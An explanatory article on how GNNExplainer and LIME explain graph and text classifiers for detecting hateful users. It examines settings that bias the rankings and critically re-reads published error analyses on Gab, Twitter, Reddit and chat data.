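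The two sides can be far apart even for a user with one neighbour. Suppose the logit is −4 without the neighbour's message and +4 with it. The classifier is nearly certain in both cases, with an entropy of 0.09. If the connection is kept half the time, the average entropy is therefore also 0.09. But at a mask value of 0.5, the logit is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible. A half-strength connection also corresponds to nothing in the data, where a user either follows an account or doesn't.

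The theory thus motivates the edge mask but does not show that the mask finds the best subgraph. Ying and colleagues report that in practice, with suitable penalties, the procedure often reaches a local minimum that corresponds to a good explanation. Tests, including their own benchmarks with known answers, are needed to measure how often this happens.

### What the software minimises

For the question "why does the trained model predict this label?", Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy loss:

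loss = −log P(Y = y | G = A ⊙ σ(M), X)

Here y is the label to explain and A lists the connections in the computation graph. M holds one unrestricted number for each connection, σ converts it to a mask value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each connection by its mask value. The loss is small when the classifier, run on the weakened graph, gives label y a high probability. Two penalties are usually added to this loss.

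PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* shows how a widely used Python library carries out the search:

1. It draws the numbers in M at random around zero, so that every mask value m = σ(M) starts near 0.5.
2. It runs the classifier with each message multiplied by its mask value.
3. It calculates the total loss, L = −log P(y) + 0.005 · (sum of all m) + 1.0 · (average of −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)).
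4. It changes each number in M slightly in the direction that lowers L.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, by default 100 times.

In the four-neighbour example, with all mask values at 0.5, strengthening a hateful neighbour's connection lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.24, while strengthening a harmless neighbour's connection raises it at a rate of 0.12. The first update therefore increases the mask values for hateful neighbours and decreases them for harmless ones.

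The size penalty, which is 0.005 times the sum of the mask values, keeps the explanation small. Without it, a connection with no effect on the output could keep its starting mask value. The entropy penalty pushes mask values away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. It doesn't measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label, although the formula is the same.

The size penalty has a stronger effect than its small coefficient suggests, because it applies to each connection separately while averaging dilutes each message. In a neighbourhood of four, a +2 message adds 0.5 to the logit. Among n neighbours it adds 2/n. For a user near the probability of 0.57, the benefit of keeping the message falls below the penalty once the user has more than about 170 neighbours. Past that point the penalty lowers the weights of even the connections that most support the label. Messages from two steps away reach this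 point sooner, since the network averages them twice. With 23 neighbours at each step, it divides such a message by about 530. The comments in PyTorch Geometric's code recommend adjusting the coefficient to the average number of connections per node. An analyst who leaves it at 0.005 for a dense social network may get a ranking in which the procedure has tried to switch off nearly every connection.

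The number of updates also affects the scores. PyTorch Geometric uses an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient. With steady gradients, each number in M moves by about the learning rate, 0.01, at every update. After 100 updates it has moved by about 1, which takes a mask value from 0.5 to roughly 0.73 or 0.27. The default explanation is therefore far from a clean division into kept and dropped connections. The rescaling also means that the numbers for strong and weak connections move at about the same speed if their effects are in the same direction. The resulting scores therefore separate supporting from opposing neighbours better than they separate strong supporters from weak ones, which is a drawback if the analyst wants to rank the ten most influential neighbours.

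As with LIME, two people using GNNExplainer can get different explanations because their settings differ. Oßwald's (2023) particle physics thesis, *Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks for tt+X events*, used 800 updates, reasoning that the random starting values need time to fade and that extra updates only require more computation. PyTorch Geometric's tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, uses 200. The penalties also vary. Another library, Dive into Graphs, sets both edge coefficients to 0.001 in its *Source code for dig.xgraph.method.gnnexplainer*, which makes the entropy penalty a thousand times weaker than PyTorch Geometric's. Ying and colleagues' settings also include a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, which PyTorch Geometric's loss leaves out.

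### Thresholding

The mask scores every connection, but the analyst still has to decide how many to show. Ying and colleagues lower a threshold until the explanation reaches a chosen size, which they set to 10 for real-world graphs. If several connections tie at the threshold, they keep them all. They then keep only the connected piece that contains the user.

That last step makes sense because messages travel only along connections. In the line A–B–C from the first section, C's posts can reach A only through B, so a high score for the connection between B and C means little if the connection between A and B is gone.

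PyTorch Geometric's documentation for its explanation tools, *torch_geometric.explain*, lists a fixed cut-off, a fixed number of top entries, or no threshold as options. If that number is ten, the analyst gets ten connections even when the user's own posts determine the label and no neighbour has much effect, just as LIME always lists ten words.

Ying and colleagues also suggest a way to summarise many explanations for one class. They pick a typical node, align the other nodes' subgraphs with that node's, and take the median strength of each connection. This works best when the same shape recurs. In their data on molecules that cause mutations, for instance, the method identified a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. They acknowledge that alignment is hard when neighbourhoods vary, and those of social media users vary a great deal.

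### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can also learn which node features mattered. The original version uses a feature mask F with one entry per feature, shared by all the nodes in the explanation. The search adjusts F together with the edge mask.

The obvious way to remove a feature is to set it to zero. But a feature can matter precisely because its value is near zero while other nodes have large values, and setting it to zero would then change almost nothing. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a value drawn at random from those that occur in the data:

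X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

X_S holds the true values and Z holds the random draw. A feature keeps its true value where F is 1 and takes the random value where F is 0. PyTorch Geometric's code instead multiplies the features by the mask, so masked features shrink towards zero and the original problem returns.

Readers can interpret a feature mask only if they know what the individual features mean. In the molecule data, each feature stands for a kind of atom, so Ying and colleagues could check that the mask picked out carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen. With word counts as features, the mask would pick out words. Das and colleagues' graph classifier, however, takes 100 doc2vec numbers per user. A mask might show that coordinates 12, 37 and 81 mattered most, but readers could not tell which words were responsible.

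Each doc2vec coordinate mixes many words, and the coordinates are also arbitrary. Rotating all the doc2vec vectors together with the weights that turn them into word predictions would change the coordinates but leave the predictions exactly the same. Nothing in training makes coordinate 37 correspond to slurs, politics or any other topic, and a second training run would give it a different meaning. Zero has no special meaning either, so shrinking a coordinate to zero doesn't remove a word or a topic.

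An analyst who wants to know which words influenced the graph classifier can run LIME on it. The analyst holds the graph fixed, deletes words from the posts of the user or a neighbour, recomputes that person's doc2vec vector, and records the classifier's new probability. All the difficulties with LIME and doc2vec apply here too.

### From scored connections to ranked neighbours

Das and colleagues used GNNExplainer to obtain the ten most influential nodes for each prediction they studied. The original method doesn't produce such a list, because it scores connections. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) notes that once an explainer has chosen the connections, the nodes follow. This determines which nodes belong to the explanation, but not their order. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, likewise object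 that explanations in the form of subgraphs don't rank the neighbours.

For a direct neighbour with a single connection to the user, that connection's score is a natural choice for the neighbour's score. But in a two-layer network, a neighbour can influence the user by several routes, and people two steps away have no direct connection, so one needs a rule for turning connection scores into node scores. For another explainer, PGExplainer, Llorente and colleagues give each connection's score to the node that sends the message. *Illuminati* (2023), which explains graph classifiers used in cybersecurity, takes the geometric mean of a node's outgoing scores and combines it with the scores of the node's features.

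The ranking of neighbours can depend on the rule used. Suppose a user U receives messages from B and D, B and D also send messages to each other, and C sends messages only to B. The scores are 0.9 for B to U, 0.1 for B to D, 0.6 for D to U, 0.6 for D to B, and 0.7 for C to B.

| Node | Outgoing scores | Highest | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
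| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The most influential node is B when nodes are ranked by highest score, D when ranked by the sum, and C when ranked by the geometric mean, even though C never sends U a message directly. Das and colleagues do not state which rule produced the top ten in their error analysis.

Many programs store a mutual connection as two one-way connections. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that an explainer may score the two separately, and that one can rank them individually or as a pair. Dive into Graphs has an option that forces the two scores to be equal.

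Current software leaves the choice to the analyst. PyTorch Geometric returns an edge mask with one number per connection and, on request, a node mask with a number for each node, each feature, or each feature of each node. DGL, another library, returns a feature mask and a subgraph. A node mask with one number per node gives a ranking without any conversion, and Llorente and colleagues chose this form for GNNExplainer. They ranked nodes by the mask values before applying σ, because high values otherwise bunch together near 1. However, a node mask weakens a person's features but not their connections, so it measures how much the content of their posts matters. A paper that reports "influential neighbours" should therefore state the kind of mask and any conversion rule.

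An edge mask also can't show how much the user's own posts mattered. Many graph networks include a user's own vector by adding a self-loop, a connection from the user to themselves. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, self-loops that a layer adds get a fixed mask value of 1, so the search never weakens them. The influence of the user's own text therefore isn't masked while the search ranks the neighbours, and it can reverse their ranking.

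### The same neighbours, the opposite ranking

A second user has the same four neighbours and the same messages, but the user's own contribution is −0.8 instead of −0.2. The logit is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the classifier labels this user "not hateful", with a probability of 0.57. The table gives the probability of each user's predicted label when GNNExplainer keeps different messages.

| Messages kept | First user: P(hateful) | Second user: P(not hateful) |
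|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| only +2, +2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| only −1, −1 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| none | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest with the two hateful neighbours for the first user and with the two harmless ones for the second. An analyst who compares the top neighbours would conclude that only the first user has hateful neighbours, even though the two neighbourhoods are identical.

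(The table assumes that the network keeps dividing by four. Di Mauro and colleagues confirm that PyTorch Geometric's mask works this way, multiplying messages after the network has set their weights, whereas deleting the connections from the graph would change the weights of the rest.)

The reversal follows from GNNExplainer's loss, which favours connections that make the predicted label more probable. GNNExplainer therefore selects neighbours who support that label, and the neighbours with the largest effect can rank last. This happens to the second user's two hateful neighbours. Blocking them raises the probability of "not hateful" from 0.57 to 0.79, a difference of 0.21 when calculated from the unrounded values. Blocking the two harmless neighbours lowers it from 0.57 to 0.45, a difference of only 0.12.

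Unlike a LIME weight, a mask value has no sign, so a neighbour with a low score may have no effect or may be strong evidence against the label. These two cases need very different treatment in an error analysis.

For the second user, the last row of the table shows that the probability of "not hateful" is 0.69 with no messages from neighbours, higher than with messages from all four. Together, the neighbours therefore lower the probability of this label, and the user's own posts account for the prediction. The ranking does not show this, and the edge mask still presents two neighbours as the explanation.

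GNNExplainer's objective seriously affects studies that compare groups of predictions. Where hateful neighbours tend to send messages that raise the probability of "hateful", the influential neighbours will tend to be hateful for users the classifier flags and harmless for users it passes. This difference would appear even if both groups had the same neighbours. Because the objective produces part of any such pattern, a comparison with all of the users' neighbours is needed to see whether it accounts for the whole difference.

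### Which label to explain when the prediction is wrong

When the classifier is wrong, the analyst has to choose either the predicted label or the true label as y in the loss. According to Ying and colleagues, the predicted label suits the question "why does the model predict this?", and the true label suits "how could one make the model predict the desired label?"

PyTorch Geometric offers the same choice under less clear names. Explanations of type "model" use the predicted label, which the software computes, while those of type "phenomenon" use a label the analyst supplies.

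Suppose the second user is actually hateful and the classifier has missed them. With the predicted label as the target, GNNExplainer ranks the harmless neighbours highest, which shows what supported the mistake. With the true label as the target, it ranks the hateful neighbours highest, because keeping only their messages raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.43 to 0.55. The graph therefore contained enough evidence to correct the label if the harmless neighbours had not offset it.

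Both results are useful, but confusing them would be a serious mistake, because they differ even when the classifier and graph are the same. Explaining predicted labels will show hateful influential neighbours for the hateful users the classifier caught and harmless ones for those it missed, while explaining true labels will show hateful ones for both groups. Das and colleagues do not state which label they used in their error analysis, which makes their lists of neighbours for misclassified users harder to interpret.

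The predicted label is the better target for explaining what the classifier did. Llorente and colleagues argue that a network that misclassifies a node has still used some neighbours, and that deleting those neighbours should change the wrong answer. They therefore test explanations against the original prediction, whether or not it was correct. The true label also has a practical weakness because it comes from annotators. If an annotator mislabelled a harmless user as hateful, an explanation of the "true" label would list whichever neighbours best support that mistake.

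Running GNNExplainer once for each label is worthwhile for misclassified users, because a single mask does not show whether a neighbour supported or opposed the error. With two labels, a connection that makes one more probable makes the other less probable. If a hateful user was classified as "not hateful", a neighbour who scores high for "not hateful" and low for "hateful" supported the error, and a neighbour with the reverse pattern opposed it. A neighbour who scores low both times probably had little effect, unless the user has so many neighbours that the size penalty has lowered all their scores. The second run requires another hundred or so passes through the classifier.

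## When does each kind of classifier fail?

A classifier that reads only posts can miss hateful users who seldom write anything openly hateful, while one that also uses the network can miss those whose connections look harmless. Das and colleagues drew these conclusions from the users on whom their best text classifier and best graph classifier disagreed. Both conclusions are plausible, and later studies support parts of them. But the LIME and GNNExplainer results are weaker evidence than they first appear, partly because of how the researchers chose the users.

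### How the researchers chose the users

Gab is a social network with loose moderation, and Das and colleagues started from a collection of 381,000 of its users. A random sample would have contained few hateful ones. They therefore used a score from Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2018), in *Spread of hate speech in online social media*, which depends both on a user's own words and on whom the user reposts:

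1. Everyone who wrote at least ten posts containing one of 45 hate terms, mostly slurs, starts with a score of 1. On Gab this gave 2,769 "seed" users. Everyone else starts with 0.
2. Each user's score then becomes a weighted average of their own score and the scores of the accounts they repost. The weights are the shares of the user's activity that consist of their own posts and of reposts from each account.
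3. The second step runs five times.

Mathew and colleagues wanted to find hateful users who avoid the listed terms, for example by posting images (about 46% of Gab posts had an attachment). They relied on homophily, expecting such users to repost others like themselves.

Suppose a user has written ten posts, none with a listed term, and has reposted a seed user five times. If the seed user reposts nobody, and so keeps a score of 1, the first user's score is 1/3 after one round and 0.87 after five. Now suppose another seed user writes slurs but devotes a third of their activity to reposting a harmless account. Their score falls from 1 to 0.13 over the same five rounds. Under the cut-offs that Mathew and colleagues used, the first user would count as hateful despite never having written a slur, while the seed user who wrote at least ten posts with slurs would not.

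Das and colleagues used the score only to decide whom to label. They grouped users into three tiers by score and drew 300 from each, all with at least ten posts. The two doctoral students who labelled them did not see names or followers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.772, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers dropped disputed cases, 798 users remained:

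| Score tier | Hateful | Not hateful | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 57 | 217 | 21% |
| medium | 108 | 129 | 46% |
| high | 258 | 29 | 90% |

In the data, 61% of hateful users come from the high tier, where people tend to repost users of slurs, and 58% of harmless users come from the low tier. This favours a graph classifier, because the sampling itself made hateful users more likely to have hateful connections.

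Hateful users on Gab as a whole may be much less well connected to each other. Mathew and colleagues counted 1,055 users with scores of at least 0.75 and 62,827 with scores below 0.25. If 90% of the high scorers and only 2% of the low scorers are hateful, there are more hateful users among the low scorers (over 1,250) than among the high scorers (about 950). The comparison is rough because the two studies drew their boundaries differently, but it suggests that the hateful users who are hardest to classify from the graph could be a minority of the hateful users in the test data but a majority of those on Gab.

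Other evidence suggests that hateful users are well connected. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) reports that on Gab, Twitter and Reddit, users closer to the densely connected core of the network tend to be more hateful. Ribeiro and colleagues, who collected the Twitter data, also found that their median hateful user was more central than the median normal user. They too sampled users with a score of this kind, based on 23 terms and two rounds of averaging, and drew up to 1,500 users from each of four score bands.

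### How well the classifiers performed

Das and colleagues trained each classifier on between 5% and 80% of the labelled users and tested it on a separate 20%, repeating this five times with different test users. The 5% training set has about 40 users on Gab and about 250 on Twitter. The table gives the average macro F1 for five of the 14 models they compared. DeepWalk represents each user as a vector learned from random walks through the network, without using any text. GCN (graph convolutional network) combines neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, whereas GAT and AGNN use attention to set them.

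| Model | Information used | Gab, 5% | Gab, 80% | Twitter, 5% | Twitter, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doc2vec with logistic regression | text | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.758 |
| DeepWalk with logistic regression | network | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| GCN | text and network | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| GAT | text and network | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.782 |
| AGNN | text and network | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.787 |

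On both platforms, AGNN trained on 5% of the labels beat doc2vec trained on 80%. The graph models also had access to the posts of unlabelled users, but this alone doesn't explain the gain. A transductive support vector machine, which used those posts but not the network, did worse than doc2vec with logistic regression.

On Twitter, the network alone scored higher than the text alone, and with 80% of the labels AGNN added less than 0.01 to DeepWalk's score. On Gab, text alone scored higher than the network alone, and GCN and GAT scored below doc2vec even though they used both. AGNN's success on Gab therefore can't be credited simply to knowing who follows whom. One plausible reason GCN and GAT did worse is that the Gab graph has 13.8 million follow links among 47,000 users, or about 290 per user, and combining so many neighbours' vectors drowns out the user's own posts.

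These scores do not show how many users each classifier got right that the other got wrong, and Das and colleagues do not report those numbers. Their error analysis can therefore suggest reasons for failures but cannot establish which failure is more common.

### The users on whom the classifiers disagreed

For the error analysis, Das and colleagues selected from the Gab and Twitter predictions at most 20 users whom only AGNN classified correctly and at most 20 whom only doc2vec classified correctly. They used LIME to find the top ten words for doc2vec and GNNExplainer to find the ten most influential neighbours for AGNN, then labelled those neighbours by hand as hateful or not.

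| | Only AGNN was right | Only doc2vec was right |
|---|---|---|
| AGNN's prediction | hateful | not hateful |
| Average share of posts with a listed hate term | 2% | not reported |
| Examples of LIME's top words | "fam", "girlfriend", "earthnext", "pack" | not reported |
| Average number of hateful users among the ten influential neighbours | 7 | 4 |

The users in the left-hand column were hateful. Those on the right appear to have been hateful too, because Das and colleagues discuss them as isolated hateful users, but they do not state this when describing the sampling.

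In their interpretation, doc2vec missed hateful users who rarely used slurs because it reacted to irrelevant words, while AGNN caught these users because they had hateful neighbours. AGNN missed hateful users whose neighbours were mostly harmless, but doc2vec caught them from their own posts.

### Do sparse slurs explain the text classifier's misses?

Das and colleagues compare the 2% with a figure of 5% for cases where doc2vec is typically successful. They do not say how many users the 5% covers or how much those users vary. This matters because one user can shift the average of a small group. If the comparison group had 20 users, a single one who used listed terms in 60% of their posts would add three percentage points to the average and could account for the whole difference.

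The mix of platforms could also matter. According to Das and colleagues, both hateful and harmless users on Twitter average about one post with a listed term. If the users doc2vec missed came mostly from Twitter and those it classified correctly came mostly from Gab, the 2% and 5% would partly reflect a difference between the platforms. Separate figures for each platform would show whether this happened.

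A slur list also measures only one form of hate. *Hate begets Hate* (2019), another study of Gab, notes that such a list misses spelling variants and that many users spread hate through images, videos and links. A user with slurs in 2% of their posts may therefore be hateful in many more of them. This makes the explanation more plausible, because doc2vec receives only the words, not the images. On Twitter, Ribeiro and colleagues found that hateful users swore more than normal users but used fewer words related to hate, anger and violence. A text classifier that depended on openly hateful vocabulary would have trouble identifying such users.

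LIME's top words add little to this argument. The classifier predicted "not hateful", and harmless words like "fam" and "girlfriend" are reasonable evidence for that label, even if they look wrong to someone who knows the user is hateful. Das and colleagues do not give the sign or size of the weights, so a reader can't tell whether "girlfriend" supported the wrong label, opposed it or hardly mattered. "Earthnext" is probably two words that ran together when the researchers removed links and punctuation, which would be a fault in the data preparation rather than in what the classifier learned.

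### How many hateful neighbours would one expect?

Seven hateful neighbours out of ten is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of hateful users among all of these users' neighbours. Das and colleagues do not report this rate, but the studies behind their data allow rough estimates.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that 41.5% of hateful users' retweets on Twitter went to other hateful users, 13.1% went to normal users, and 45.4% went to users nobody had labelled. The base rate is therefore between 42%, if all the unlabelled users were normal, and 87%, if all were hateful. Among labelled users alone, it is 76%. Ten retweeted accounts picked at random could easily include seven hateful ones.

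The estimate for Gab is lower. Mathew and colleagues report that a hateful user is 22.75 times more likely to follow another hateful user than a non-hateful one. This compares the chance of a link for each possible pair of users. Because non-hateful users are so numerous, they can still make up most of the accounts a hateful user follows. The study counted 42,400 follow links among hateful users and about 840,000 between the two groups. Its other figures imply that about 107,000 of the latter ran from a hateful user to a non-hateful one. So about 28% of the classified accounts that hateful users followed were hateful:

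42,400 / (42,400 + 107,000) ≈ 0.28

This estimate is probably too low for hand-labelled neighbours, because the study counted only users with high scores as hateful. Applying the shares from the low and high tiers in Das and colleagues' sample raises it to about 40%.

By that standard, seven out of ten is clearly above the base rate on Gab, and four out of ten, the figure for users AGNN missed, is ordinary. On Twitter, seven out of ten may be ordinary. The published averages pool the two platforms, so we can't make either comparison with the actual data.

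Chance is a smaller concern here than the choice of neighbours. If the number of hateful neighbours per user had a standard deviation of three, the average over 20 users would have a standard error of about 0.7. A gap between averages of seven and four would then be unlikely to arise by chance, provided both groups had about 20 users.

The more serious problem is that GNNExplainer tends to select neighbours who support the predicted label. AGNN predicted "hateful" for the users it alone got right and "not hateful" for those it missed. A user on Gab has hundreds of connections, so there are normally enough neighbours supporting either label to fill a list of ten.

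The lists for the users AGNN missed still included four hateful neighbours, so they were less one-sided than this bias might make them. The bias could still have been strong, because a hateful neighbour whose posts resemble harmless ones can support a "not hateful" prediction. The reported numbers are compatible with either a real difference between the neighbourhoods or no difference.

### Replacing the user's own posts

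Das and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on GNNExplainer. They replaced the doc2vec vector of each hateful Gab user in the test set with the average vector of the harmless test users, and left the connections unchanged. 51% of AGNN's previously correct "hateful" predictions stayed the same. When they gave harmless users the average vector of the hateful users, only 7% of the previously correct "not hateful" predictions stayed the same.

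They conclude that hateful users have a distinctive neighbourhood and that AGNN benefits from it. The 51% supports this. All the hateful users received the same vector, so a classifier that used only the user's own text would have given them all the same label. AGNN flagged only about half of them, so the difference must come from the network.

The 7%, however, shows that AGNN relied heavily on what Gab users themselves wrote. These harmless users kept all their connections, yet changing their text vectors turned 93% of the correct predictions into "hateful". If AGNN had relied mainly on neighbours, most of these users would have kept their label. Even among hateful users, the change reversed about half of the correct predictions, so neighbours could outweigh a user's own text only some of the time.

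The asymmetry between 51% and 7% has several possible causes. Hateful users may have more distinctive neighbours, as Das and colleagues suggest. Alternatively, the average hateful vector may be stronger evidence for "hateful" than the average harmless vector is for "not hateful". An average of many users' vectors may also resemble no real user, and AGNN might respond to it unpredictably.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate text from network, because AGNN's attention weights depend on the user's own vector. Suppose a harmless user's vector has a cosine of 0.9 with a harmless neighbour's and 0.1 with a hateful neighbour's, and the replacement vector reverses the two. With β = 2, the hateful neighbour counts five times as much as before. Some of the 93% may have changed label because the new vector made AGNN weight the user's neighbours differently. Isolating the effect of the user's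 text would require holding the attention weights fixed during the replacement.

### Training on one platform and testing on the other

Das and colleagues also trained each classifier on one platform and tested it on the other without further training. Precision and recall in the table are for the hateful class.

| Training → test | Model | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter → Gab | AGNN | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
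| Twitter → Gab | doc2vec | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gab → Twitter | AGNN | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gab → Twitter | doc2vec | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

AGNN, the graph classifier, had a lower macro F1 than doc2vec, the text classifier, when the researchers trained it on Twitter and tested it on Gab. It found almost all the hateful users but also flagged many harmless ones. If the test covered all the labelled Gab users, the reported scores imply that AGNN wrongly flagged about 43% of the harmless users and doc2vec about 27%. Das and colleagues emphasise AGNN's slightly higher F1 for the hateful class, 0.81 against 0.79. But doc2vec's F1, precision or recall must be misreported, because a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77 cannot give an F1 above 0.77.

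AGNN did far better in the other direction. When trained on Gab, Doc2vec would wrongly flag about 870 of the 4,427 normal Twitter users, compared with about 200 for AGNN. Das and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since many Twitter users write offensive words without hateful intent. Another likely cause is that 53% of the labelled users on Gab are hateful but only 11% on Twitter, so training on Gab biases a classifier towards labelling too many Twitter users as hateful. AGNN was trained on the same labels, but the mostly harmless accounts around normal Twitter users seem to have kept it from flagging so many of them.

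These results fit the idea that a user's neighbours shift the prediction towards the label common among them. This prevents false positives where most users are harmless, but it may have caused false positives on Gab, where even a harmless user may follow many hateful ones.

### Guilt by association on Twitter

Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, examined this pull without GNNExplainer. They trained GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that aggregates information from a sample of each user's neighbours, on the same Twitter data. They then compared the neighbours of users it classified correctly with those of users it misclassified.

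Only 3% of the normal users whom GraphSAGE classified correctly had hateful neighbours, compared with more than half of the 492 it wrongly flagged as hateful. These figures imply that a normal user with a hateful neighbour had roughly a two-in-three chance of being flagged, while one without had a chance of about 6%.

This is stronger evidence about neighbours than a list from GNNExplainer, because nobody selected the neighbours for supporting the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the errors. The wrongly flagged users also used about 16% more words from hate lexicons than correctly classified normal users, and their tweets were even more negative than those of hateful users, so GraphSAGE might have flagged many of them for their text alone.

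Ahmed and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful users the classifier caught had a normal neighbour, but only 51% of those it missed did. This complicates the explanation based on isolation, because if normal neighbours had misled the classifier, the missed users should have had them more often. Many of the missed users probably had few connections and, since most users in the Twitter graph had no label, no labelled neighbour.

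A hateful user can be "isolated" in two ways. They may be surrounded by harmless accounts, which give the graph classifier misleading evidence, or they may have hardly any connections, which leaves it very little evidence beyond their own posts. Das and colleagues mention both when discussing AGNN's limits, but their top-ten lists are relevant only to users with misleading neighbours.

The hateful users whom GraphSAGE caught and those it missed used hate-lexicon words about equally often, and 37.5% more than normal users. The missed users expressed more positive sentiment. Frequent slurs therefore did not guarantee detection. This does not contradict the claim that text classifiers fail when slurs are sparse, because GraphSAGE also used the network.

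### What reading the misclassified users' tweets revealed

Ahmed and colleagues also read up to 200 tweets from each of 40 randomly chosen users, 20 wrongly flagged as hateful and 20 missed. They judged that a quarter of the false positives really were hateful and that the annotators had mislabeled them. The other false positives included users who were offensive but not hateful, some who wrote negatively about minorities, and ambiguous cases.

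The researchers judged that 40% of the missed users were not hateful. One had vigorously opposed the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and annotators had apparently mistaken the strong language for hate. The real misses included hate against unusual targets, such as old people or Native Americans, and implicit hate, such as approving references to what Hitler would do. Neither kind of hate depends on the user's neighbours, so these misses are failures in how the graph classifier handles text.

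Label errors matter a great deal when researchers study cases where two classifiers disagree. If an annotator labelled a harmless user as hateful, a classifier that correctly clears the user is counted as wrong. In a group of only 20 users, eight such errors would change the apparent pattern. The Gab labels are probably more reliable, since experienced annotators made them and the researchers dropped disputed cases, but Das and colleagues also used Twitter data.

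In this study, the network of users had its clearest benefit for African-American users. Ahmed and colleagues identified 136 of them with a dialect model and a manual check, and annotators had labelled 128 of these as normal. A neural network that used text and account activity wrongly flagged 26 of the 128 (20%), compared with 15% of other normal users. The best GraphSAGE model flagged none of the 128. Some words that are hateful from outsiders are ordinary within a community, and the network of users can indicate which community a user belongs to. Because the group is small, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

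Across the whole dataset, the graph classifier, GraphSAGE, wrongly flagged about 250 fewer normal users than logistic regression on text and account activity, but missed about 30 more of the 544 hateful users. GraphSAGE had a precision of 46.1% and a recall of 76.8%, compared with 37.6% and 82.1% for logistic regression. A different threshold would trade one kind of error for the other, so a fairer comparison is the chance that a model ranks a random hateful user above a random normal one. This was 90.8% for GraphSAGE and 89.9% for logistic regression. Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a wider gap on the same data, 95% against 88%, with decision trees as the text model. The graph classifier's advantage therefore depends partly on how good the competing text classifier is.

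### Errors in conversations

Other researchers have compared text and graph models on single comments. Connections in these graphs usually link a comment to its reply, so a comment's neighbours show its context rather than whom its author associates with. The errors are related but not identical.

*Qualitative Analysis of a Graph Transformer Approach to Addressing Hate Speech* (Hebert, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 Reddit discussions and presented five, comparing how two text models and two graph models scored comments for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 4. In a forum about a drag competition, a fan used a reclaimed slur about themselves while praising an outfit. The text models scored the comment 4 and 3, and the graph models scored it 1 and 2. In a men's rights forum, the text models scored the comment "Feminism is cancerous anyways" 1 and 0, while the graph models scored it 3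 and 2. The text models thus scored comments too high or too low when their meaning depended on where they were posted.

Hebert and colleagues acknowledge that the graph models tended to score heated debates as hateful even when they were mostly civil. For example, in a discussion of the war in Ukraine, a user wrote that it had happened under President Biden's watch. Both text models scored this comment 0, while both graph models scored it 3.

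This difference arises partly because the models were trained on different tasks. The graph models learned to predict how hateful the discussion after a comment would become, while the text models learned to judge the comment itself. A graph model's high score for a provocative but civil remark can therefore be a correct forecast. Hebert and colleagues had developed one of the graph models and chose the five discussions to illustrate particular situations, so the examples show that these errors occur but not how often.

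In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) tested how much context helps on a larger set of about 25,000 Reddit comments. A text model based on BERT, a widely used language model, had an F1 of 0.745, and adding the reply graph raised it to 0.762. Both models did worse on comments where annotators said they needed the conversation to recognise abuse. The text model got 70.7% of these right and the graph model 74.1%, compared with 81.7% and 84.2% of the comments that made sense alone.

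Nouri and colleagues conclude that the graph helps most where context is essential, but the gains were 3.4 and 2.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty of one to three points on the individual percentages. The data show that comments which depend on context are harder to classify. They are weak evidence that the graph helps more with those comments. Simply joining the earlier comments to the text did not help overall (F1 0.742), so how a model receives the context seems to matter.

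One of their cases shows a failure caused by a graph network's design. The comment "No u" was abusive because it belonged to an exchange that began with a homophobic insult three replies earlier. Only models with three or more layers caught it. Das and colleagues' AGNN has two layers, so it has the same limit.

### When nobody reacts to the abuse

*Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) provides the most direct recent comparison of text and graph errors, using French chat messages. Its text models received only the message being classified, while its graph models received a network of who addressed whom around the time of the message, with almost no information about what anyone wrote. This separates the two sources of evidence more cleanly than AGNN does, since AGNN also receives the user's text.

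The best learned text representation reached a macro F1 of 81.0 and the best learned graph representation 80.6, but the two models failed on different messages. Only the text model detected an order to "get the hell out of my chat", because the other users ignored it and so it didn't affect the structure of the conversation. Only the graph model detected "shoutout to Yuuki!", which looked friendly but was abusive because the same user had posted it many times in a row. The graph model also caught irony and innuendo that other users reacted to.

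An ignored insult poses the same problem as an isolated hateful user, because the text contains evidence of abuse but the people around the author give no sign of it. The graph model's successes with irony are also less useful to a platform that wants to act immediately, since it has to classify a message before anyone has reacted to it.

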